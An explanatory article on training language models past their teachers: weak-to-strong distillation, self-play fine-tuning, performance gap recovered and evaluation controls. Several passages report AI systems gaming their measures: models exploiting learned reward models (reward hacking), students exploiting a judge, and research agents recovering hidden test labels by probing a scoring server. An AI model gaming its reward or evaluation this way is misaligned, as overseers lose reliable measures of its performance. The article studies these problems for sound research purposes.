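# Training a language model past its teacher: weak-to-strong distillation and self-play fine-tuning

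## What it means to train a model past its teacher

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. Developers first train it on a large body of writing (pretraining), then train it further (fine-tuning) so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves problems. Fine-tuning needs a training signal, meaning any information about which outputs to make more likely. The signal often comes from a teacher, either a person or another model, and the model that learns from it is the student.

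Weak-to-strong distillation and self-play fine-tuning are two families of methods for producing a student that is better than its teacher. In weak-to-strong distillation, a more capable model learns from a weaker one. In self-play fine-tuning, a model trains against its own earlier versions. These methods are appealing partly because expert labels are expensive. Developers may also need a way to train future models whose output no human reviewer could properly assess, such as a million lines of code.

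It isn't obvious that either family should work. Suppose a teacher gets 70 questions out of 100 right. A student that copied it perfectly would give the same answers, including the 30 wrong ones. More training wouldn't help, because the training signal vanishes once the student's outputs match the teacher's, as *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (Xie, Luong and colleagues, 2019) points out for image classifiers. So a student that ends up better must have copied imperfectly in ways that helped, or drawn on a source besides the teacher. That source also determines how far the student can improve.

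### How a model learns from a signal

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It gives every possible next token a probability, picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its tokens:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers and $y_{<j}$ for the tokens written so far.

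Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to make example answers more probable, by minimising $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ averaged over the examples. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* that this loss reaches its minimum when the model's distribution of answers equals that of the examples. A model trained to that minimum would therefore reproduce the examples' flaws as well.

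Distillation is training on a teacher model's outputs, or on the probabilities behind them. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) explain that these probabilities carry information about how the teacher generalises. For example, a classifier that sees a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but a far larger one than it gives "carrot". In one experiment they removed every handwritten 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. In speech recognition they distilled an average of ten networks into a single student, which ended just short of its teacher, as is ordinary for distillation. The student classified 60.8% of sound frames correctly, against 61.1% for the ten together and 58.9% for a network of the same size trained without the teacher.

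To say how closely a student matches a teacher, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and its value depends on their order. If $p$ gives two answers 50% each and $q$ gives them 90% and 10%, then $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is about 0.51 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is about 0.37. In distillation, training reduces the divergence between student and teacher. In reinforcement learning, the divergence usually serves as a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

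Preference training replaces the model answer with a comparison. For each prompt there is a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

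where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\sigma$ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how tightly the leash holds. The loss falls when the model raises the preferred answer, relative to where it began, by more than it raises the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round get more weight. For a student that is meant to outgrow its teacher, the attraction is that ranking two answers is often easier than writing a good one, so a teacher can supply a useful comparison on a problem it couldn't solve.

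Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses no teacher. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program marks each one right or wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a basic form in which a correct answer gets a positive reward and any other gets zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports an influential example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by sampling 16 answers per question. For mathematics, the program compared the final answer with a known solution, and for code it ran test cases. A second reward covered formatting. The algorithm then scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right, and format is ignored, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, no answer scores higher than the others and the model learns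 nothing from the question, so this method can only reinforce what the model already gets right occasionally.

### Three claims that often run together

"The student surpassed its teacher" can mean any of these:

- The student scores above its teacher.
- The student scores above its own starting point, that is, the same model before the training in question.
- The student does something that neither it nor any source of its training signal could do before.

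A model can outperform its teacher even if the training made it worse. Suppose a model already scores 80% on a test when prompted well, and we fine-tune it on labels from a model that scores 60%. If it then scores 70%, it is better than its teacher but worse than it was before training. In ordinary distillation into a small model, the student tends to improve but stay below the teacher.

In the best-known weak-to-strong experiments, reported in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2. On language tasks, the student outperformed its teacher and typically closed about half of the gap between the teacher's score and the score GPT-4 reached with correct labels. The fraction closed is called the performance gap recovered (PGR). Because GPT-4 did better still with correct labels, the result does not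 require the student to have gained a new ability.

In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from Chen and colleagues, a model learns to prefer example answers to those of its previous version. The results mainly support the claim that a model can surpass its starting point. Their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on public benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16. Part of the training signal comes from the human-annotated dataset, which supplies the preferred answers. In the method's theory, training is finished when the model's answers have the same distribution as those in the dataset. This can explain a gain over the starting point, but a model better than the examples would need another explanation.

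New ability is by far the hardest to establish. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average single-attempt score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But a base model that averages 15.6% was already solving some of the problems some of the time. Single-attempt scores don't show whether it could never solve the others or could solve them occasionally, say, once in fifty tries. Finding out requires sampling the base model many times on each problem.

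### Where a gain can come from

There seem to be four candidates, and a real training run may draw on several at once.

One source of improvement is knowledge that the student already has from pretraining. Burns and colleagues base their case on the idea that a model that can write complicated code should also have some representation of whether the code does what the user asked, so the weak labels only have to elicit that knowledge, not teach it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, cites a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones in reinforcement learning for some models, including Qwen2.5-Math. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must have been in the model already, perhaps as a habit that the training made more frequent. A higher score after training with a checker therefore doesn't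 by itself prove that the checker taught the model anything.

Errors can also cancel out. In *Who Said What*, Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) trained a small network to read handwritten digits after corrupting the labels once, before training began. The network got 1.01% of test digits wrong when trained on correct labels, 2.29% when half the labels were wrong, and 8.23% when 80% were wrong, so the student was far more accurate than the labels it learned from. When 80% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the nine other digits, the correct digit still gets 20% of the labels and each wrong digit gets about 9%, so the student learns the correct digit because it is the most common label.

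This works only if the errors are random, as Guan and colleagues say. If a teacher labels every sloppy 7 as a 1, the student can learn that error as a consistent rule. A weak model's mistakes look more like this. Burns and colleagues describe them as dependent on the particular example and much harder to deal with than uniform noise. The digit experiment proves that a student can be more accurate than its labels, but it is a poor guide to how much a language model will gain from a flawed teacher.

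A checker adds information that neither the student nor any teacher needs to have already, such as whether a program passes its tests. Of the candidates, it has the strongest case for producing new ability, because successes can build on one another over many rounds. The gains are limited to what the checker can test. For example, a program that compares only final answers will reward a right answer reached by faulty reasoning.

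Extra computation can also provide a better teacher. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME rose from 77.9% to 86.7%, with no further training, when its developers sampled repeatedly and took the most common answer. A student trained on such voted answers has a better teacher than any single attempt by the same model. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) describes earlier work that used majority votes as rewards, and treats it as a form of sharpening, which shifts probability towards answers the model already favours. This gain is hard to separate from pretrained knowledge, because voting depends on what the model already knows. Where the model's most common answer is wrong, voting reinforces the error.

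### Older ways of beating the teacher

The idea predates language models by decades. In learning theory, a weak learner is a procedure that does only slightly better than random guessing. Schapire (1989), in *Strength of weak learnability*, proved that any class of problems that can be learned weakly can also be learned strongly, and showed how to convert a weak learner into a strong one. The boosting algorithms that followed train the weak learner repeatedly, change the mix of examples each time so that its errors fall in different places, and combine the results by a weighted vote. This cancels errors but takes extra computation, and it requires true labels throughout.

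Some game-playing programs have learned by playing against themselves. TD-Gammon did this for backgammon in the 1990s, and AlphaGo Zero did it for Go in 2017, surpassing human players without studying their games. Self-play works in these games because the rules determine the winner however badly both sides play, so the program doesn't need a stronger player to judge the result. Its opponent also improves as it does, which keeps the practice at a useful difficulty.

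In image recognition, a student trained to copy its teacher can outperform it. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues trained a network, then trained a second one of identical design to match the first one's outputs. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, one student cut the error rate from its teacher's 17.69% to 16.69%. A second student of the same teacher, with a different random seed, reached 16.62%. A third student, trained to match the second, reached 16.44%, but the next generation's error rose to 16.72%, so the gains soon stopped. On the easier CIFAR-10, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers.

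The teachers had learned from true labels and generally reached 100% accuracy on the CIFAR training images, so their outputs on those images pointed the students to the right answer nearly every time. The language models in the same study, whose teachers fitted the training text much less well, improved only when the student also saw the true labels. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* (2022) later found that an ensemble of successive born-again networks did worse than an ensemble of networks trained independently from scratch, so the succession of teachers seems less special than it first did.

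Xie and colleagues deliberately made the student's task harder than the teacher's. The teacher labelled undistorted photographs from a pool of 300 million unlabelled ones. The student, which was at least as large as the teacher, had to reproduce those labels from distorted images while random parts of its network were switched off. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of photo classification, rose from 85.0% to 88.4%. They attribute 0.5 points of the gain to the larger network and 2.9 to the method. They ran three rounds, with each student becoming the teacher for the next, and accuracy reached 87.6%, 88.1% and then 88.4%. The final round also used more unlabelled images per step.

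Training the student without noise tests whether noise keeps it from merely copying the teacher. With 1.3 million unlabelled images and a teacher at 83.3% accuracy, a student of the same size reached 83.9% with noise and 83.2% without it, no better than the teacher. With 130 million images, the student trained without noise still beat the teacher, but by 0.3 points instead of 1.1. Noise prevents the student from copying the teacher exactly, and the unlabelled images give it many more examples on which to learn consistent predictions.

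Burns and colleagues distinguish their work from both image studies in two ways. The students in those studies started from random weights and had access to true labels, whereas a pretrained language model in their setup already has knowledge from pretraining and learns only from a weak labeller.

### Why open-ended text is harder than a board game

Mathematics and programming resemble Go in that a program can often check whether an answer is right. Most writing can't be checked this way, because no rules determine which of two essays is better or whether medical advice suited the patient. A model can still compete with its earlier version on such tasks, but someone or something has to pick the winner. SPIN always counts the example answer as the winner. Otherwise developers use a judge, a model that scores or ranks answers without access to the ground truth, and a student can learn to produce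 answers that the judge rates more highly but that are no better.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had seen models exploit such rewards during large-scale training (reward hacking). They did use them for general requests, which had no checker, but confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage because longer exposure risked the same exploitation. The checker also didn't cover everything that readers care about. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained on rule-based rewards alone, mixed English and Chinese within its reasoning and was weak at general writing.

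What a practitioner can try depends on what is already in hand.

| In hand | Route | Likely source of a gain | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak labeller | Fine-tune a stronger model on its labels | Knowledge already in the student; errors that cancel out | Consistent errors in the labels; what the student learned in pretraining |
| A weak model's checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning | Apply the change in its log-probabilities (the policy shift) to a stronger model | Information that the weak model's reward brought in; knowledge already in the student | Whether a change that helped the weak model suits the strong one |
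| Demonstrations | SFT, then SPIN against the model's previous version | Knowledge already in the student; detail in the examples that SFT failed to capture | The quality of the examples |
| A judge | Sample several answers, rank them, and train on the preferences | Knowledge in the student and the judge; extra computation | The judge's errors, which the student may learn to exploit |
| A checker | Reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts | Outside information; extra computation | What the checker can test; problems the student never solves |

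## What to measure before claiming a gain

Whichever route a developer takes, a claimed gain rests on four scores from the same test:

- the teacher's score
- the untrained student's score, with its best prompt and in its best reasoning mode
- the strong ceiling, which is the score the student's base model reaches after training on correct labels
- the student's score after the training in question

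The first three don't depend on how the experiment turns out, so developers can record them before they have a promising result to protect.

### The performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues combine three of these scores into the performance gap recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{teacher}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. If the teacher scores 60, the trained student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5.

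The PGR formula doesn't include the untrained student's score. If the student already scored 80 with a good prompt, training lowered its score by 5 points, but the PGR is still 0.5. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) calls the small model's score the starting performance, which is easy to misread because the PGR scale starts at that score, while the student's own score before training may be different.

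PGR can also understate a method's gain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines how a student at 60% could reach 75% by learning from a small, task-tuned teacher at 70%. If the ceiling were 90%, the PGR would be only 0.25, although training would have closed half the gap between the student's starting score and the ceiling. It seems best to report the student's gain over its starting score, in percentage points, alongside the PGR.

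The ratio is also unstable when the teacher is close to the ceiling. With a teacher at 88 and a ceiling at 90, half a point of noise in the student's score moves the PGR by 0.25. Errors in the other two scores also matter. A student at 89 has a PGR of 0.5, but if the ceiling run scores 89.5 instead of 90, the PGR becomes 0.67. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026), which studies how models recognise an author's style, had the same problem with a similar recovery ratio. Its main figures use a simpler measure, the share of cases that the model ranks correctly.

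The ceiling also depends on how the ceiling model is trained. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues gave the student an extra round of training on unlabelled text from the task. That round also helped models trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling model too before computing the PGR. Otherwise, they would have attributed gains from the extra text to the weak labels.

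PGR doesn't measure whether using the weak teacher was worthwhile. The teacher usually learned its task from a small set of correct labels, and the developer could have trained the strong model on those labels directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) proposes an "outperforming ratio" to compare the two approaches. It is the excess risk (roughly, the avoidable error) of the directly trained model divided by that of the weak-to-strong student. If the directly trained model has 4 points of avoidable error and the student has 5, the ratio is 0.8, so direct training worked better.

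### Two senses of "weak"

A teacher can be weak because it is smaller than the student or because it scores lower on the task. Often only one of these is true, and Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of each in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*. They use on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and a teacher scores every token.

In the first setting, the teacher signal comes from a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. The trained version averages 48.8% on four competition-mathematics tests, while the 8-billion-parameter student starts at 17.0%, so the teacher is weaker than the student only in size. The student finishes at 51.8%, which is 34.8 points above its starting score but only 3.0 above the trained teacher.

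In the second setting, the training signal comes from two off-the-shelf models that average 14.9% and 1.7%, both below the student, which rises from 17.0% to 23.0%. This gain is much smaller than in the first setting but more surprising, because none of the models involved could already score 23.0%. In the first setting, most of the gain clearly comes from the reinforcement learning of the small expert.

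A claim about supervising models that are better than their supervisors requires a teacher that scores lower than the student. A teacher that is only smaller is good enough when the goal is to save money by training a small expert and passing its skill to a large model.

### The untrained student at its best

A poor baseline can make training look more effective than it is. Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting on seven language tasks. For their largest models, prompting with five worked examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many of the tasks. Without that comparison, someone could have credited the training with knowledge that a few examples would have brought out.

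A base model with a bare prompt is the wrong baseline for measuring a gain from training, because changing how its answers begin can recover part of that gain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compared a 4-billion-parameter base model with its reinforcement-trained version on 120 AIME problems. Forcing the base model to begin its answers with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning, with no change to its weights. That opening did not recover the other 65%, so the result isn't a reason to dismiss the training.

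Formatting causes a similar confusion, because a program that looks for an answer between certain tags will mark a correct answer wrong if the model omits the tags. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) therefore scores answers both strictly and leniently, to separate learning the format from better reasoning. Short training runs mostly taught the format. When training continued for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper counts as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

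The best settings also differ between models. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models do worse without their chat template (the markup that separates the user's words from the model's), while some base models may do better without one. A low limit on answer length cuts off long reasoning and lowers the score. They recommend tuning the sampling settings separately for each model, so the untrained student should be tuned as carefully as the trained one.

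Many recent models can also switch long reasoning on or off. The 17.0% baseline that Yu and colleagues report is for Qwen3-8B in non-thinking mode, which is the right baseline for measuring how their method changed that mode. But a user who can switch thinking on would also want to know how the trained student compares with the original model in thinking mode.

### Controls

Each control tests a duller explanation for the gain.

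| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| More SFT on the same data | The student just needed more training |
| Direct reinforcement learning of the student, with equal compute | The same budget would have achieved as much without a weak teacher |
| A teacher of the student's own size | Copying any teacher helps, so the weak one contributed nothing special |
| Several training seeds | One run was lucky |
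| Tasks that nobody used while developing the method | The method exploits a quirk of one dataset |
| Problems newer than the models | The models saw the test during training |

Comparing against further SFT is especially important for self-play fine-tuning, because it reuses the SFT examples. Comparing against a same-size teacher matters because students have improved by copying a teacher of identical design, as in the born-again networks.

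An equal-compute comparison has to count the compute used to train the teacher. Yu and colleagues' mathematics expert went through 500 steps of reinforcement learning before the student's 100 steps of distillation. In their main comparison, the method beats SFT and ordinary on-policy distillation on mathematics. The comparison leaves out direct reinforcement learning on the 8-billion-parameter model, whose compute the method is meant to save. It therefore supports choosing this form of distillation over the other two methods, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a developer with enough compute for direct reinforcement learning would give up by using distillation instead.

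#### Held-out tasks

The strongest case for held-out tasks comes from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for weak-to-strong methods. They gave the agents a small teacher, a larger student and a remote server that returned a PGR for each set of predictions. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a chat preference dataset and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days.

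Some of the agents' findings were about the datasets. On mathematics, they noticed that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. On code, they grouped solutions by which model had probably written them and learned which groups tended to be right. Neither trick involves learning from a weak teacher, but both still worked on the test split that was meant to differ from the training data, which shows that a harder subset of the same dataset can share its patterns.

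The researchers then applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and code, changing only their settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while the second had 0.75 on mathematics and made performance on code worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from the base model. Even so, 0.97 is a poor predictor of how the method would perform elsewhere.

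An average test score can hide failures of this kind. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) examined specialist models with nearly identical average scores over five difficulty levels, but the best specialist was far ahead of the others on harder problems. Breaking the score down by difficulty requires no further testing, since the answers have already been collected.

#### Contamination

Burns and colleagues warn that their student may have met many of the test tasks in pretraining, at least indirectly. That would make its knowledge easier to bring out than knowledge no human had written down. Most outsiders can't search a model's pretraining data, so they compare its scores on an old test and a newer one.

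Hochlehnert and colleagues compared gains on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. LIMR, a reinforcement-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points above its base model on the 2024 problems but 0.9 points below it on the 2025 problems. Oat-Zero, trained from the same base, gained 7.3 points in 2024 and 0.1 in 2025. By contrast, DeepScaleR, which started from a different model, gained 8.3 and 8.0.

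They attribute the vanishing gains to overfitting, which is plausible, but the 2024 and 2025 tests weren't equally hard. The untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 20.7% on the 2024 test and 8.7% on the 2025 one, and the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found that most models did substantially worse on the 2025 problems than on those of most other years. Comparing gains instead of scores partly corrects for the difference in difficulty, but it doesn't help if the new problems were out of reach for a model of that size. It also doesn't show whether the test leaked into the training data or developers tuned their method until the 2024 score went up.

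### How noisy a small test is

AIME has 30 problems when both of its papers are counted, so a single problem is worth 3.3 points. If a model's true accuracy is 50%, one run has a standard error of about 9 points:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{30}}\approx 0.091$$

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on three mathematics tests and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is hard to believe for AIME, because with independently sampled answers the standard deviation on 30 problems can't exceed about 9 points. The largest value for AIME 2024 in their main results is 8.9, which is still enough to hide most published gains. The reported gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on several tests, but over ten runs Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from.

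The usual remedy is to sample many answers per problem and average. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) gives an approximate variance for a test with $Q$ problems and $k$ samples of each:

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Qk}$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy. For 30 problems and $p=0.5$, the standard error falls from 9.1 points with one sample to 2.3 with 16, 1.1 with 64 and 0.8 with 128. The paper recommends at least 64 samples and uses 128 for its main results. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this kind of noise by re-running the same trained models on AIME with 32 samples per problem. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.2 points, less than the 1.6 given by the formula. The formula doesn't account for problems that a model always or never solves, which add no sampling noise.

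Averaging doesn't produce new problems. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates two kinds of noise:

$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance between questions}+\text{variance between answers to the same question}$$

Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the sampling noise. Suppose a model solves the same 15 AIME problems every time, so its sampling noise is zero. On another 30 problems from the same source, it might well solve 12 or 18. *CritICL* (2026), which tests a way for small models to guide larger ones, always takes the model's most probable next token, so repeated runs would differ little. It therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling the problems, and its intervals on both editions of AIME are wide.

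Comparing two models question by question, or pairing, removes much of the noise between questions, because hard problems tend to be hard for both models. Wang uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, as an example. With one answer per question and no pairing, two models need to differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing or averaging over several answers per question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

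Thirty problems can still be too few, even with unlimited samples per problem. Suppose training helps on some problems and hurts on others, so that the true change per problem has a standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the average change is then 3.7 points, and the gain has to exceed about 7 points to be significant. Detecting a gain of 3 points would require a larger test or several tests.

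A larger test helps only if its problems are different enough. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. The standard deviation of the single-attempt score was 2.65 points with 100 problems drawn from the full pool, but 9.24 points when the 100 problems came from only 10 templates. Since the standard deviation falls with the square root of the number of independent problems, the second set was about as informative as eight independent problems. The standard formula for error bars still counts them as 100, which makes the error bars too narrow.

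None of this accounts for randomness in training. Two runs that differ only in their random seed produce different models, and on one question-answering test, Wang found significant differences between such pairs more often than chance would explain. Taking more samples from one model can't measure this variation, so the developer has to train several. Hochlehnert and colleagues also saw one model's AIME score vary by up to 8 points between computing clusters, which is a good reason to measure all four scores on the same hardware and software.

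### Choosing checkpoints with correct labels

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that scores best on a labelled test. In weak-to-strong experiments, this choice uses information the weak teacher is supposed to lack. These experiments simulate a supervisor who can't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, and who therefore couldn't tell which checkpoint was best.

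Burns and colleagues measured the effect of stopping training at the step with the best accuracy on correct labels, which they call cheating and not a valid method. On language tasks, this raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over the end of training, and by 10 points over stopping according to the weak labels. For reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of two answers people prefer, the improvement was about 5 points. The effect also depends on the training method. On language tasks where the student was far stronger than its teacher, stopping by correct labels instead of weak ones added about 15 points under ordinary fine-tuning, but only about 5 with a training loss that lets the student disagree with its teacher. If the checkpoint is chosen this way for only one of two methods, most of the difference between their results may come from that choice.

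Some of the apparent benefit comes only from picking the checkpoint with the highest score. If ten equally good checkpoints are each tested once on AIME, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best score will be on average about 7.7 points above their true accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of problems and reporting its score on another removes this bias, but the choice still relies on correct labels.

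Repeated testing can leak the same information. Wen and colleagues' agents could request unlimited scores, and in an extreme case one agent trained with many random seeds, kept the best model and used it to train the next generation. Agents also recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Limiting submissions suppressed this only when the limit was very strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

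Human researchers do a slower version of this whenever they revise a method after seeing its test score. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. They did not use GPT-4 or about half of the language tasks in that process, so those results are better evidence than the rest.

A developer with no correct labels can fix the number of training steps in advance or use the weak labels to decide when to stop. A developer with a few hundred correct labels can reasonably use them to choose a checkpoint, provided that competing methods can use the same labels, including to train the strong model directly.

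## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

Most work on weak-to-strong training goes back to an experiment that Burns and colleagues published at OpenAI in December 2023. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They had no such systems to test, so they put a small model in the place of the person and a large one in the place of the system. The procedure has four steps:

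1. Split a labelled dataset in half and fine-tune a small pretrained model on the first half, with its correct labels. This model is the weak teacher.
2. Have the teacher label the second half.
3. Fine-tune a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the strong ceiling.

All three models are then tested on questions with correct labels. On most tasks, the teacher's labels are probabilities ("70% likely to be right") instead of right-or-wrong verdicts, so the student also learns the teacher's confidence. Questions that share a passage stay in the same half of the data, so the teacher doesn't label near-copies of examples it trained on.

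The models came from the GPT-4 family and were pretrained but not yet tuned to follow instructions. The largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. Results differed a lot between the three kinds of task in the experiment.

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR after plain fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets (ethics, common sense, sentiment and others) | Whether a statement or answer is right | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises |
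| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near zero with the smallest teachers, above 40% for some pairs close in size | PGR falls |
| ChatGPT reward modelling | Which of two replies a person preferred | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Little change |

The language result is better known, but reward modelling is closer to what developers need. A reward model scores open-ended replies, and developers use those scores to train an assistant. A weak teacher that can't train a good reward model is therefore of limited use for training assistants. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language and reward results as an open question.

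Another problem with the chess result is that the models had seen games by players rated 1800 or higher in pretraining and could solve some puzzles without fine-tuning. Some large students trained by much weaker teachers did worse than they had before fine-tuning, and PGR doesn't measure that drop.

### The confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning pushes the student towards the teacher's answer whether or not that answer is right. Burns and colleagues' best remedy on language tasks was to let the student's own opinion count as well:

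$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),f_w(x)\big)+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\hat f_t(x)\big)$$

- $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer in example $x$ is right.
- $f_w(x)$ is the teacher's probability, which is the weak label.
- $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to a verdict: 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$, and 0 if it isn't.
- $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest when the student's probability equals the target.
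- $\alpha$ is the weight on the student's own verdict. It starts at zero and rises over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms are equivalent to training on a single target, $(1-\alpha)f_w(x)+\alpha\hat f_t(x)$. Suppose the teacher gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 60%, which is above the threshold, so $\hat f_t(x)=1$. At the start of training, $\alpha$ is 0 and the target is 0.3, which pulls the student down towards the teacher. Once $\alpha$ reaches 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, and the same example pushes the student up, away from the teacher.

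The researchers reset the threshold for every batch so that exactly half of the examples lie above it. This assumes that half of the answers are right, which they ensured by balancing the datasets. With unbalanced data, they say, the proportion should come from the teacher's predictions. They consider this balancing practical only when there are few possible answers, so it doesn't apply directly to free text.

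For GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher, the confidence loss raised the typical PGR from about 50% to nearly 80%. The improvement was larger for the smallest teacher and largest student, where the median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. The loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students, and it didn't help on datasets where larger models do worse even with correct labels. Both failures make sense, because the method reinforces the student's existing predictions, whether or not they are right. It needs a student whose initial predictions are usually better than the teacher's labels, and a developer without correct labels can't easily check that.

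### Bootstrapping and generative fine-tuning

On chess puzzles, training worked poorly when the student was much larger than the teacher, so Burns and colleagues tried bootstrapping. The smallest model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels a new set for the next, and so on up to the largest. They used two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles at each stage. PGR improved, especially for the largest students, and accuracy no longer levelled off as student size increased.

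Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on language tasks and none on reward modelling. This is roughly what one would expect from the table above, because several short steps help if PGR is high for short steps and low for long ones, and only chess had that pattern.

For reward modelling, the student first went through generative fine-tuning, an extra round of training on unlabelled text from the task. It learned to reproduce all the replies in the comparison data, including those people had ranked worst, without seeing the rankings. This was meant to make the qualities that distinguish replies more prominent inside the model before it trained on weak labels. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra round. PGR reached 30 to 40% when correct labels were used to choose the checkpoint.

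The paper acknowledges that the student may have learned what a good reply looks like from a source better than its teacher, because some of the replies came from people or stronger models. A cleaner experiment would use only replies written by weaker models.

The researchers found no significant gain from stronger weight decay, dropout, low-rank updates (LoRA, which restricts how far fine-tuning can change each layer), averaging the weights over training, or adding random noise to the labels, though they did not fully tune each method. Keeping only the examples on which the teacher was most confident helped when its labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping when accuracy reached around 70–80%.

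Discarding hard examples can leave a model no better at hard problems, even when the remaining labels are correct. In a separate chess experiment, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct labels. The models improved on the test as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did about as well as before fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

### When the student learns the teacher's errors

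With unlimited data and enough training, plain fine-tuning should produce a perfect copy of the teacher and a PGR of zero. The student can outperform its teacher because training stops well before that point. When the student is much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on the true task often rises at first, then starts to fall well before it has seen the whole dataset once. As accuracy falls, the student is learning to predict the teacher's labels, including the mistakes, even on new examples. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises examples it has seen repeatedly.

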